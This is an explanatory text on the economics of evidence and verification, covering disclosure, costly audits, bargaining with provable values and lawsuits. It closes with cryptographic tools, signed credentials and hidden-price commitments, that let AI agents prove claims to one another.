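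If a department shows nothing, the dean estimates its value as the buyer does with a silent seller, which gives 41 for history, 33 for physics and 24 for law. The best rule favours history, because its silence is the least suspicious. History gets the post unless physics or law proves a value above 41, in which case it goes to the department that proves the highest value. The dean would follow this rule even without committing to it, because it always gives the post to the department he thinks is most valuable. Each department does best to disclose whenever its value is above its own threshold, whatever the others do.

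### When a promise helps

Commitment can be very valuable if the receiver cares only about being exactly right. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a sender has a number from 1 to 1,000 and wants the receiver to guess as high as possible. The number 1,000 is twice as likely as any other and is the only one the sender can't prove. The receiver gets a payoff of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

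Without commitment, the receiver guesses 1,000 whenever the sender shows nothing, because that is always the most likely number. The sender can't do better than a guess of 1,000, so she never proves anything, and the receiver is right only 2 times in 1,001. If he could commit to guessing 0 after silence, every sender with a provable number would prove it, and he would be right 999 times in 1,001. But he would be tempted to break his promise, since he would now know from the sender's silence that the number was 1,000.

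This doesn't happen if the receiver wants to minimise his squared error. Guessing 0 when the number is 1,000 would then be a very bad mistake. The best guess after silence is about 62, with or without commitment, and only senders with numbers below that hide them.

A promise can also help if different types want different things. Hart and colleagues describe two equally likely types of professor. One is worth 60 and has no evidence. The other is worth 30 and has a rejection letter. The second type wants a salary as close as possible to 50, because higher pay would bring duties he dislikes. Without commitment, he hides the letter and the dean pays everyone 45. If the dean could commit to paying 30 to professors who show a rejection and 75 to those who don't, this professor would show his letter, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. Salary would then differ from worth by 15 for one type instead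 of both. The dean would need to be bound by his promise, because he would know that a professor without a letter was worth 60 and would rather pay 60 than 75.

Ben-Porath and colleagues found one condition that explains most of these results. Commitment adds nothing if there is a best rule under which the receiver doesn't care what an indifferent sender does. This is true when there are only two outcomes and every type has a strict preference between them, or when the best rule involves no randomness and each type always wants a higher reward or always a lower one. In the salary example, the dean's best rules leave the professor with the letter indifferent between showing it and hiding it, but the dean cares very much which he does. Commitment also matters when the receiver has to pay to check claims, because he would rather skip a check that he expects to confirm the claim.

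Most of these results concern a receiver who wants to judge correctly, but a seller who sets a price wants to maximize profit. If a buyer is equally likely to value a good at 50 or 100, the seller's expected profit rises with the price up to 50, drops sharply just above it, and then rises again up to 100. She has two best prices, so Hart and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover her. Ali and colleagues found that when buyers can show evidence of their value before a monopolist names a price, truth-leaning rules out inefficient outcomes but leaves almost every efficient division of the gains possible.

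## Paying to check claims: audits and costly verification

The professors and tenants in the last section had their own documents and chose whether to show them. A borrower who says his business has earned nothing may have no proof, or none that his lender would trust, but the lender can pay an accountant to check the books. Economists call this *costly state verification*, and they have mostly studied when a check is worth its cost.

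### Why loans have fixed repayments

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) wanted to explain why so many contracts ignore information that ought to matter. A small company's bonds, for example, pay the same amount after a good year as after a very good one. In his model, only the borrower sees what a project has earned, but a check reveals it without error. The borrower and lender agree in advance when to check and what the borrower will pay.

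Suppose a lender funds a project that costs 30. The project returns between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and checking the borrower's claim about the return costs the lender 10. Suppose also that checks aren't random, so the borrower knows which claims will lead to one.

The borrower must then pay the same amount, *R*, after every claim that the lender doesn't check, because otherwise he would always make the claim with the lowest payment. The lender can't collect more than *R* after a check either, because a borrower who owed more would make an unchecked claim and pay *R* instead. Checking someone who can afford *R* is therefore a waste of money. But if the return is below *R*, the borrower can't pay in full, and the lender has to check that he isn't pretending.

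After a check, the lender should take everything. This allows him to break even with a lower *R*, which means fewer checks. The lowest *R* that covers the loan solves

*R* − *R*²/200 − *R*/10 = 30.

The first two terms are the average payment, and the third is the average cost of checking. The solution is an *R* of about 44.2, so the lender checks 44 percent of the time and spends an average of 4.4 on checking. If the borrower could keep a fifth of the return when he defaulted, *R* would have to be 50, and the lender would check half the time.

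This is an ordinary loan, with a fixed repayment and an investigation only if the borrower defaults. Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, showed that this standard debt contract is the best one in a simple model of this kind. Townsend's borrower dislikes risk, so the best contract in Townsend's model can let the borrower keep something in default. Townsend also used the argument to explain why insurance policies have deductibles. If the insurer pays nothing for small losses, nobody has to verify them.

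The borrower in the example keeps 15.6 on average, compared with 20 if the lender could see the return for free. A lender can expect at most 40.5 from any repayment, after paying for checks, so no lender would use a loan like this to finance all of a project that costs 45, even though the project would return 50 on average. Gale and Hellwig likewise found that investment falls below the efficient level when bankruptcy is possible and costly.

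### Random audits

Checking every default deters lies, but a smaller chance of a check can be enough. Suppose the project instead returns either 20 or 100, with even odds, and the loan is still 30. If the lender checks every claim of 20, he spends 5 on checks on average and must charge successful borrowers 50 to break even.

Now suppose the lender audits only two in seven of these claims, chosen at random, and takes everything from anyone he catches lying. A borrower with 100 who claims 20 loses 100 if audited and 20 otherwise. His average loss is 42.9, so he gains nothing by lying if the repayment is 42.9. At that repayment the lender breaks even, and his average spending on audits falls from 5 to 1.4.

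Townsend found that random audits could outperform his own debt contract, and called this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme". If the lender could punish liars severely enough, he would need to audit almost nobody. In the example, the lender can take only what the borrower has, so he must still audit more than a quarter of low claims.

Border and Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder*, studied the same problem for a tax office that chooses taxes, audit rates and penalties. The best policy generally uses random audits, which are less likely at higher reported incomes because nobody gains by overstating their taxable income. It also gives rebates to people whose audits show they reported honestly.

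The rebates make lying less attractive. Suppose people with an income of 60 should pay 40 on average and people with 100 should pay 50. Without a rebate, the office has to audit one in six claims of 60 to stop richer people from making them. If it instead audits one in ten, charges 44.4 to those it doesn't audit and charges nothing to those an audit proves honest, people with 60 still pay 40 on average. Someone with 100 who claims 60 risks losing everything in an audit and can never get the rebate, so one audit in ten is enough to deter him.

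Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, give a formula for the lowest audit rates that support any feasible schedule of average payments. They also show that an efficient contract has non-random audits only if it is a debt contract. In the first example, with returns anywhere from 0 to 100, their formula implies that the lender could do better by taking 67 percent of the borrower's earnings. He would audit two thirds of claims of zero earnings and progressively fewer of the higher claims, spending 3.6 on audits on average, compared with 4.4 under the loan. Costly checks therefore explain why debt is so common only when combined with a reason why lenders don't audit at random.

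### Why the auditor must keep his word

One possible reason is that borrowers wouldn't believe them. If the threat of an audit makes every borrower honest, then everyone who claims 20 really has 20. The lender gets 20 with or without an audit, so he would rather save the 10 it costs. But if borrowers expect him to skip the audit, those with 100 will claim 20 too.

Townsend's model avoids this problem by assuming that both sides are bound by the contract. According to *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, a set of lecture notes, debt minimises monitoring costs in his model but isn't efficient once the borrower has defaulted, because both sides could then gain by skipping the check and sharing the saving.

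If the lender cannot make a binding promise to audit, he will audit only when enough borrowers lie to make it worthwhile. In the two-outcome example, an audit costs 10 and catching a liar gains him 80, so at least one in eight low claims must be false. In equilibrium, one in seven successful borrowers lies, the lender audits 29 percent of low claims, and the repayment rises slightly, from 42.9 to 43.3.

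The damage is small because checks are cheap. If a check cost 40, a lender who could commit would still make the loan, set the repayment at 60, and audit half of the low claims. A lender who couldn't commit would find audits worth their cost only if every successful borrower lied. He would get back 20 on average under the same contract, so he wouldn't lend.

A promise to audit is especially hard to enforce when the audits are random. A lender who must check two defaults in seven can skip a check and say that the draw came out that way, whereas anyone can see a skipped check if the contract requires one after every default. Townsend assumes that both sides know of a device, such as an urn, that produces the agreed odds. An auditor who deals with many people can also set money aside for audits in advance, which leaves him less to save by skipping them. Yim (2009) studied such budgets in *Efficient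 Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*.

### Choosing a winner without payments

A lender can punish a borrower who lies by taking his money. But the dean in the last section had a post to give to one of several departments and couldn't charge them for it. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) asked what the dean should do if he can pay to check a department's claim.

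Suppose only history and physics want the post. The value of giving it to either is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a check costs 10. If the dean never checks, he may as well choose at random, which gets him 50 on average. If he always checks the higher claim and gives that department the post only if the claim is true, both departments tell the truth. Giving the post to the winner is then worth 66.7 on average, or 56.7 after the cost of the check.

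The dean does better still by picking a favourite in advance, say history. If physics claims a value below 44.7, history gets the post without a check. If physics claims more than that, the dean checks whichever department made the higher claim, and that department gets the post if its claim is true. This *favoured-agent rule* yields 59.6 on average.

Neither department gains by lying, even if it knows the other's claim. If physics is worth less than 44.7, it could win only by making a claim that a check would expose. When physics claims a low value, history gets the post whatever history claims. Otherwise, history can win only if a check confirms its claim. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, later established a general equivalence in this setting between rules that make honesty optimal whatever others claim and rules that make it optimal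 only on average over others' claims.

The threshold is the value of physics, *x*, at which the dean's two options are equally good. If he gives history the post unchecked, he gets 50 on average. If he compares the departments and checks the better one, he gets 50 + *x*²/200 − 10 on average, because having physics as an alternative adds *x*²/200 and the check subtracts 10. The two are equal when *x* is 44.7.

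Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that no other kind of rule does better. They also showed that, other things being equal, the favoured candidate should be the one who is most expensive to check, has the best prospects or has the least uncertain value. If checking history cost 20, the dean should favour history and check someone only if physics claimed more than 53.2.

The favourite can be unlikely to win. In one example, the favourite is worth 1 on average and is very expensive to check, while the rival is worth between 0.99 and 1.99 and costs almost nothing to check. The dean checks the rival whenever its claim is even slightly above 1, so the favourite gets the post only a little more than 1 percent of the time.

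The dean didn't need to promise to follow his rule when the departments had free evidence, but here he does, because he knows that the claim he is about to check is true.

### When penalties are small

The dean's rule deters lies because a liar loses the post. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) studied a case where the truth comes out only after someone has won a prize, and the penalty for lying is limited. Suppose a liar loses 60 percent of the prize's value. A weak candidate must then have at least 40 percent of a strong candidate's chance of winning, or he will lie. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks a winner at random from the shortlist.

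When penalties are small, giving people exactly what they deserve also takes a lot of checking. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) imagine students who grade their own home exams. The teacher can make some of them retake the exam under supervision, and she must never give an honest student less than he earned.

The best rules set a minimum grade that students can have without a check. The teacher then checks each higher claim with probability

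(claim − minimum grade) / (claim + penalty),

where the penalty is how far below zero she can push a liar's grade. At this rate, a student who exaggerates expects exactly the minimum grade, which he could have had anyway. The table applies the formula to scores spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| Minimum grade | Average excess in grades | Students checked if liars get 0 | Students checked if liars get −100 |
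|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 20 | 2 | 48% | 19% |
| 50 | 12.5 | 15% | 7% |

If the worst grade is 0, the teacher must check everyone to grade with perfect accuracy. She can avoid about half of the checks by giving away 2 points on average. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) finds a similar compromise when someone dividing up a budget can audit only a fixed number of claimants. The best rule combines targeted random audits with allocations that differ from what that person would choose if they knew the truth.

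### Tests that miss some lies

Real checks are also imperfect. Shops that offer student discounts often use an online service to verify that a customer is a student, and some false claims get through. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) models such checks as pass–fail tests. A person reports a type, the rule-maker chooses a test, and the person's chance of passing depends on their true type.

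In their model, anyone can fail a test on purpose, so a test can reward only those who pass. For example, a good pianist can play badly, so an audition can't identify bad pianists if playing badly wins the prize.

The rule-maker's problem is much simpler if each type has one test that best distinguishes it from all the others. He can then ask each person's type and give the matching test. If honest people always pass, this works whenever passing directly as another type is at least as likely as doing so through a third type in two independent steps. Green and Laffont's nested range condition is the special case where every lie either always succeeds or always fails.

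Ball and Kattwinkel apply this to a seller with one item and a buyer who knows what it is worth to him. Suppose that value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the item costs the seller nothing. If she cannot check his value, her best price is 50. He buys half the time, so she earns 25 on average.

Suppose the seller can test what kind of customer the buyer is, which determines his value. Honest buyers always pass. A buyer who understates his value by 10 passes 61 percent of the time, and one who understates it by 40 passes 14 percent of the time. Anyone who fails can walk away without paying, so losing the item is the only punishment.

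By their formula, the seller should now sell to everyone with a value above 19.6 and charge more to those with higher values. A buyer who values the item at 50 pays 34.4, and one who values it at 100 pays 80.4. The buyer with a value of 50 could ask for the price of 21.9 meant for someone with a value of 30, but he would fail the test nearly two thirds of the time and lose an item he values well above its price.

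With the test, 80 percent of buyers get the item instead of half. Trade captures 96 percent of the possible gains, up from 75 percent, and the seller's average revenue rises from 25 to 35.9. Buyers' average gain falls slightly, from 12.5 to 12.1. If the test were perfect, every sale would go through, but the seller would take the whole gain.

These figures depend on the seller keeping to her price list. A buyer who values the item at 100 tells the truth because the seller has promised to charge him 80.4. Once he has passed the test, she would rather charge him 100.

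## Whether proof of values restores efficient trade

Most sellers don't commit to a price list before a buyer proves what he would pay. If a buyer proves that he values a piano at 60, the seller may ask for 60. So whether proof leads to efficient trade, and who gains from it, depends mainly on who sets the price after the buyer shows his evidence.

### Splitting the difference

Suppose the piano's seller and buyer can each prove how much they value it, and a fixed rule sets the price. If the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, the price is the midpoint between the two values. The rule treats a silent buyer as valuing the piano at 100 and a silent seller as valuing it at 0. Either can still refuse the deal.

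If the seller values the piano at 40 and the buyer values it at 60, the price is 50 when both disclose, and each gains 10. If the buyer stays silent, the price is 70, so he refuses and gains nothing. Whatever the two values are, staying silent can only worsen a trader's price, so both disclose, and the piano changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. The average gain is the full 16.7 per pair. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit of 14.1 doesn't apply, because a seller whose value is 40 can no longer pretend it is 52.

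The rule's harsh assumption about silent buyers is also correct. Under any milder assumption, buyers would prove their values in turn, starting with the lowest, and silence would unravel.

The split doesn't have to be equal. If the seller gets 90 percent of the difference, the buyer pays 58 with proof and would face a price of 94 without it. But if she gets all of it, he pays 60 and gains nothing from proving his value.

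The rule also has to bind the seller, who would rather ask for 60 once she has seen the buyer's evidence, and it has to use proven values. Splitting the difference between prices that the parties choose can work badly even when everyone knows everyone's value. In *Who Should Know What?*, three buyers and three sellers, all AI agents, submitted prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95 percent of the possible gains when they learned only the ranking of everyone's values, but 64 percent when they learned the exact values. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so many worthwhile deals failed.

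### Checking a whole market at once

In a larger market, a midpoint rule can work without anyone proving an individual value. In *Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026), an independent source certifies one fact about all the traders together.

Suppose there are ten sellers, who each value their piano at 20 or 60, and ten buyers, who each value one at 40 or 80. A registry that knows the true values counts the sellers at 60 and the buyers at 80, and announces only whether the total is odd or even. Everyone then reports their own value. An organiser matches buyers with sellers to maximise the reported gains, and each pair trades at the midpoint of their reports. If the reports don't fit the announcement, she cancels every trade.

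A single lie changes the total by one, so it is always detectable. Nobody can gain by being the only liar, so honest reporting is an equilibrium with efficient trade. If there are more possible values, the registry needs as many different announcements as there are types on the side with more types, regardless of the number of traders.

Vaccari stresses that the registry's information must come from a source other than the reports. The check also does not detect two lies that cancel out, and in other equilibria the reports never match and nobody trades. With only one buyer and one seller, the scheme keeps neither value private, because each trader could combine the announcement with their own value to work out the other's.

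### When the seller names the price

In Ball and Kattwinkel's example, the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The good is worth nothing to her and between 0 and 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. Without evidence, she charges 50 and earns 25 on average. The buyer gains 12.5 on average, and another 12.5 in potential gains from trade is lost.

If the buyer can prove his exact value, there is an equilibrium in which he always does. The seller assumes that a silent buyer has a value of 100 and charges him 100. As with a perfect test, everyone trades and the seller takes the whole gain, so buyers are worse off than without proof.

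The AI agents in *Who Should Know What?* divided the gains in a similar way when one side could make only a single offer. When GPT-5.1 sellers made the offer, they took 69 percent of the gain on average if they knew only whether a deal was possible, and 97 percent if they knew the buyer's exact value. When the buyer made the offer with full information, sellers got 0.4 percent. The researchers supplied the values, so the agents didn't have to decide whether to disclose them.

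Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, found that no buyer gains from controlling what he discloses if he can only prove his exact value or say nothing. Suppose the seller charged silent buyers 40. Every buyer with a value above 40 would stay silent, because the seller would charge him his full value if he proved it. But the seller would then earn more from the silent buyers by charging 50. The price for silent buyers therefore never falls below 50, which is what buyers would pay if nobody could prove anything. Ali and colleagues compare this to privacy rules that let consumers choose only whether to be tracked online.

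### Proving a range

Buyers can do better if they can prove that their values lie within a range. Suppose each buyer proves only which of these ranges contains their value: 50 to 100, 25 to 50, 12.5 to 25, and so on down.

A seller who sees proof that a buyer's value is between 50 and 100 earns the most by charging 50, which every buyer in that range will pay. If she charged 60, she would lose a fifth of them and earn 48 on average. The same reasoning applies to every range, so she always charges the lowest value in it and everyone trades. Half of buyers pay 50, a quarter pay 25, an eighth pay 12.5, and so on. The seller's average profit is 33.3 and the buyer's average gain is 16.7, both higher than without disclosure. Buyers with values above 50 pay the same price as they would without disclosure, and almost all the others gain.

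No buyer wants to send a different message. A buyer with a value of 60 can't prove that his value is between 25 and 50. If he sends an unexpected message, such as "50 to 70", the seller assumes the highest value consistent with it and charges 70. If he proves that his value is exactly 60, he pays 60. A buyer whose value is exactly 50 can truthfully send either of two messages, and picks the one that gets him a price of 25.

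When competing buyers bid for a good of uncertain quality, the seller with the best good in any pool wants to leave the pool by proving its quality. Here, the buyer with the lowest value is the one who might want to leave, but proving his value wouldn't lower his price, because the seller already charges the lowest value in the pool.

This equilibrium also holds when it is uncertain whether a buyer has evidence. The seller can charge buyers without evidence 50 while everyone else behaves as before, and a buyer with evidence has no reason to pretend to have none.

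When every value is equally likely, Ali and colleagues show that no other set of ranges gives buyers a higher average gain. That isn't true of every market. Suppose 48 percent of buyers value the good at 30, 36 percent at 60 and 16 percent at 90. Without disclosure, the seller charges 60. If buyers at 60 and 90 form one group and those at 30 another, everyone trades and the average price is 45.6. If buyers at 30 and 60 are grouped instead, the seller charges them 30 and the average price falls to 39.6, although buyers at 90 now pay 90 rather than 60.

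### When sellers compete

Proof of exact values can help buyers if sellers compete. Ali and colleagues give an example that we can picture as two shops at opposite ends of a 100-metre street. Walking costs a customer 1 per metre, he is equally likely to live anywhere along the street, and he must buy from one of the shops. If he can't prove where he lives, both shops charge 100.

Now suppose a customer can prove his address to one shop and hide it from the other. Customers who live within 25 metres of a shop prove their address only to the distant one, which cuts its price to 0 to attract them. The nearby shop, knowing only that such a customer lives close by, charges 50. Customers nearer the middle tell both shops where they live and pay less than 50. The average price falls to 37.5. Customers were already buying from the nearer shop, so disclosure moves money from the shops to customers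 without making trade more efficient.

### Almost any division is possible

When a single seller sets the price, there can be many disclosure equilibria. *From Design to Disclosure*, by Ali and colleagues, describes the range of these equilibria by comparing disclosure with *information design*, in which someone commits in advance to a rule for what the seller will learn about the buyer's value. The seller then sets her best price given what she has learned.

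Bergemann, Brooks and Morris had already found every division of the gains that such a rule can produce. In the running example, the seller must earn at least 25, because she can always ignore the information and charge 50. The buyer can't lose by taking part, and together they can't gain more than 50. Any division within those limits is possible. Ali and colleagues prove that disclosure can get arbitrarily close to each of these divisions, even though the buyer commits to nothing.

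| Outcome | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Lost gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Every buyer proves his exact value | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyers prove ranges that halve each time | 33.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Best for buyers (approached in equilibrium) | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Most wasteful (approached in equilibrium) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Buyers can get close to their best outcome only if they can prove more than that their value lies in a single range. They must be able to prove, for example, that it is either between 20 and 30 or between 70 and 75. They can then form groups in which the seller earns the same from several different prices. Everyone in the group buys if she charges the lowest of these prices, but if she charges the highest, most go without and those who buy gain nothing. Nearly the same groups can therefore produce either the best outcome for buyers or the most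 wasteful one.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- No type does better by revealing itself exactly than by leaving the receiver with any belief that still allows for that type.
- Every message has a worst-case type, as in the work of Hagenbach and colleagues, so the receiver can respond to unexpected messages with a sceptical belief.
- Types vary continuously, and small changes in the receiver's belief can settle which of several equally good responses he chooses.

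When buyers compete, a seller who knows her quality is high gains by revealing it, which violates the first assumption and leads to full disclosure through unraveling. A buyer facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer satisfies the assumption, because proving his exact value would leave him with no surplus.

The first assumption still holds if a coin toss decides who makes the final offer. Suppose the buyer's value is 60 and both sides know it. He pays 0 if he makes the offer and 60 if the seller does, so he pays 30 on average, the same as under the split-the-difference rule. But he has much less reason to prove his value. Under the split-the-difference rule, proof lowers his price from 50 to 30. With the coin toss, proof doesn't affect the price when he makes the offer, and it leaves him with no gain from the trade when she does.

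### Which equilibria are plausible?

Hart and colleagues' truth-leaning test rules out the wasteful outcomes. A buyer who refuses the seller's price gains nothing, so even a slight preference for telling the whole truth would lead him to prove his exact value and buy at that price. But Ali and colleagues show that the seller's profit can still be almost anything from 25 to 50.

Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, reached a sharper prediction by assuming that the buyer can commit to a disclosure plan before he learns his value. Suppose his value is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the good is worth 50 to the seller. Without disclosure she charges 125, and a quarter of buyers don't buy. Among plans that divide values into ranges, the best one for the buyer reveals only whether his value is above or below 125. The seller then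 charges 125 if it is above and 100 if it is below, and everyone buys. His average gain rises from 28.1 to 31.3, and hers from 56.3 to 68.8.

They prove that the buyer's best plan always makes trade efficient and never reveals everything. If a plan left some buyers priced out, he could add a message for those buyers alone. The seller would lower her price on seeing this message and would have no reason to change her other prices. Some of the excluded buyers would then gain, and nobody would lose.

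If the buyer chooses what to disclose only after learning his value, many equilibria are possible again. Glode and colleagues apply two standard plausibility tests, and both leave only equilibria with partial disclosure and efficient trade. Under one test, excluded buyers can explain that they are about to refuse the price, and the claim is believable because only they would gain from making it. But some of the remaining equilibria are worse for buyers on average than no disclosure. If the buyer reveals only whether his value is above or below 150, everyone trades, but his average gain is 25, compared with 28.1 without disclosure.

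Glode and colleagues conclude that in markets like this one, regulators need only punish false disclosures and don't have to decide what people must reveal. This is a strong conclusion, since it relies on plausibility tests to rule out wasteful outcomes that are also equilibria. Kym Pram's *Disclosure, Welfare and Adverse Selection* (2021) gives the exact conditions under which disclosure can help some types without hurting any. These conditions apply to markets, such as insurance, where the informed party's type also affects the other side's payoff.

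### When there are only two types

The result in *From Design to Disclosure* can fail when a few types are common. *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (Mao, Paes Leme and Wang, 2021) gives an example of why. With the numbers rescaled, the good costs the seller 20, two thirds of buyers value it at 30, and one third value it at 60. Without evidence, she charges 60, so the buyers who value it at 30 don't buy.

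Suppose a third of the high-value buyers identified themselves and the others passed as low-value. A quarter of the unidentified buyers would then have a high value. The seller would earn 10 on average from them whether she charged 30 or 60, so she might as well charge 30, and everyone would trade. But no high-value buyer would identify himself and pay 60 when he could pass as low-value and pay 30. If they all passed as low-value, she would go back to charging 60.

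Low-value buyers can still prove that their value is 30 and buy at that price. Trade is then efficient, but no buyer gains anything. When there are many types and each is rare, buyers with particular values can take the place of the third who identify themselves, so no buyer has to choose the worse of two messages.

Mao and colleagues solve the problem by assuming that the buyer can commit, before learning his value, to a procedure whose result he can't interfere with. If his value is high, the procedure identifies him one time in three. With this procedure, he gains 6.7 on average, which is everything that was previously lost.

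### When both sides have private information

Commitment also lets the two sides take turns. Mao and colleagues extend the example to a seller who alone knows whether her cost is 0 or 20, which are equally likely. She still makes the final offer. The possible gains average 30, but without communication the parties get only 26.7, because a seller with a cost of 20 charges 60.

If only the buyer can send a signal, the gains rise to 29.2. The buyer prefers a signal that never fully identifies a high value, even though a high-cost seller will then sometimes charge 60 and lose a low-value buyer.

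If the seller signals first, trade becomes fully efficient. When her cost is 0, she proves it half the time. The buyer then says nothing, because he knows she will charge 30. If she proves nothing, he concludes there is a two in three chance that her cost is 20. A price of 60 is now a bigger risk to him, so he is willing to use the more revealing signal from the one-sided example, and every worthwhile sale goes through. Compared with no communication, the seller's average gain rises from 21.7 to 22.5 and the buyer's from 5 to 7.5.

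The main theorem is that trade is efficient if the parties reach a point where further rounds of signals would not help. Two rounds are always enough when the buyer has two possible values. With three values, the parties may need more. In one example, they have captured about 99 percent of the possible gains after two rounds and would still benefit from continuing. Mao and colleagues conjecture that a finite number of rounds is enough whenever each side has finitely many types, but they don't prove it.

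Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still holds for parties who can only talk, but it does not apply when each side has committed to sending verifiable signals. The model also assumes that either party can credibly refuse to receive a signal. Otherwise, one side might hold back because it knew what the other had already learned.

### Evidence before a lawsuit

Lawsuits raise the same problem, because a trial costs both sides money they could save by settling. In 1985 Joel Sobel asked who should bear the burden of proof in a dispute, and in 1989 Steven Shavell studied the sharing of information before settlement.

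Suppose a plaintiff knows what a court would award her, but the defendant knows only that the award is equally likely to be any amount between 20 and 120. A trial costs each side 10, and the defendant can make one settlement offer. His best offer is 30, which she accepts if her award would be at most 40. Out of 100 plaintiffs, 20 accept. Raising the offer by 1 would cost him 20 more in payments to them and save him 20 by settling with one more plaintiff. The other 80 go to trial, so the two sides together waste an average of 16 per dispute on trial costs.

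If plaintiffs can prove what their cases are worth, there is an equilibrium with no trials. Those with awards above 40 show their evidence, and the defendant offers each of them her award minus 10, which is what she would net at trial. The others stay silent and accept 30. The defendant saves the whole 16, and the plaintiffs are no better off than before. Plaintiffs with strong cases therefore lose nothing by keeping their evidence for trial, and some lawsuits may still go to trial.

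A rule that split the court costs saved by settling between the two sides would give plaintiffs a reason to disclose. A plaintiff with a case worth 100 would settle for 100 instead of netting 90 in court. If the rule treated a plaintiff who disclosed nothing as having a case worth 20, every plaintiff with a better case would prove its value.

Some plaintiffs may have a strong case but no way to prove it before trial. If a quarter of plaintiffs at every award level lack proof, and the defendant still makes the final offer, he can again offer 30 to anyone who shows nothing. A fifth of all disputes then end in trial. A discovery rule forcing plaintiffs to hand over any evidence they had wouldn't prevent those trials. It would only reduce the settlements of plaintiffs whose evidence showed their cases were worth less than 40.

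## Technical means for AI agents to prove things to each other

A plaintiff who can't prove her case before trial gets the same offer as one with a weak case. An AI agent bargaining for someone can have the same problem. Its owner may have goods in stock, or have told it never to pay more than 60, but the other side sees only the agent's messages. Several technical tools can provide hard evidence for some claims like these.

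### Signed credentials

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check. If a licensing body signs a statement about an agent, the agent can show the signed statement to whoever it bargains with. The receiver then knows that the licensing body made the statement and that nobody has altered it, but still has to trust the licensing body to get its facts right and guard its key.

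Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, designed certificates that list an agent's model and every tool it can use. Checking one takes 97 microseconds. Another version lets the agent prove selected facts from its certificate and hide the rest, and takes 13.8 milliseconds to check.

A credential describes an agent but doesn't show what the agent did. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) point out that whoever runs the agent's computer can swap the model, alter its inputs or show only the outputs they like. Most credential schemes assume this host is honest, although some developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

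Grigor and colleagues suggest that an agent relying on an outside web service use a notarised transcript, which proves what the service sent. Getting one typically takes less than three times as long as an ordinary request. An agent could use a transcript to prove that a bank's website showed a certain balance. But Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) caution in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that proving where data came from doesn't prove that the data are correct.

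### Committing to a hidden price

To make a cryptographic commitment, the sender computes a number from some data and sends the number. It reveals nothing about the data, but she can't later claim that it came from different data. Commitments take little computation and need no trusted third party, but on their own they prove only that the data haven't changed. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a statement about the hidden data is true while revealing nothing else.

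*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) uses both tools to let a seller commit to a price without revealing it. She may want to hide the price because a buyer could work out her costs from it. Sellers have traditionally needed a go-between for this. Goethe once left a secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher.

Suppose the price can be any whole number from 0 to 7, and the seller chooses 6, which is 110 in binary.

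1. Both sides start with two public numbers, *g* and *h*, drawn at random. For each binary digit, the seller picks a secret random power. She raises *h* to that power if the digit is 1, or *g* if it is 0, and sends the buyer the remainder after dividing by a fixed large prime. The remainder looks equally random either way, so he learns nothing about the price.
2. The buyer reports the most he would pay.
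3. If he reports 6 or more, the seller reveals the price and her secret powers. He repeats her calculation to check it, and buys at 6.
4. If he reports less than 6, she proves that the price is higher than his report.

The seller can't change the price after the first step. To pass off a 1 as a 0, she would need a power of *g* that leaves the same remainder as her power of *h*. Cryptographers believe that no ordinary computer can find such a power if the prime is large enough, though a powerful quantum computer could. Neither side may choose *g* and *h*, because a seller who knew how they were related could open a digit as either 0 or 1.

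Suppose the buyer reports 4, so the seller must prove that the price is at least 5. This is true exactly when the first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. To prove that a digit is 1, she proves that she knows the secret power of *h* behind it. If she sent *C*, which is *h* to the secret power *s*, the basic procedure is as follows. She sends *h*^*r* for a new random number *r*, the buyer replies with a random number *c*, and she answers with *a* = *r* + *cs*. He then checks that

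*h*^*a* = *h*^*r* × *C*^*c*,

again using remainders. A seller who didn't know *s* could prepare a correct answer for at most one value of *c*. Her answer reveals nothing about *s*, because *r* is random. An extension of this procedure lets her prove that she knows at least one of two secret powers without revealing which. The buyer therefore learns only that the price is 5, 6 or 7, which he could have inferred from the refusal to sell.

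The buyer can safely report his true value, because his report affects only whether he buys. A seller who hadn't committed to a price could use the report to charge him the most he was willing to pay.

With more complicated pricing rules, the seller may also need to prove that the buyer can't gain by misreporting his value. Suppose she sets one price for a 50 percent chance of getting the good and a second price for the other 50 percent. The buyer gets the first chance if half his reported value is at least as high as the first price, and he also gets the second if that half is at least as high as each price. If the prices are 40 and 10, an honest buyer with a value of 60 gets nothing, because 30 is less than 40. If he claimed a value of 80, he would get the good for 50 and gain 10. Canetti and colleagues show that the buyer never gains by lying as long as the first price is no higher than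 the second. The seller can prove that her prices meet this condition without revealing either one.

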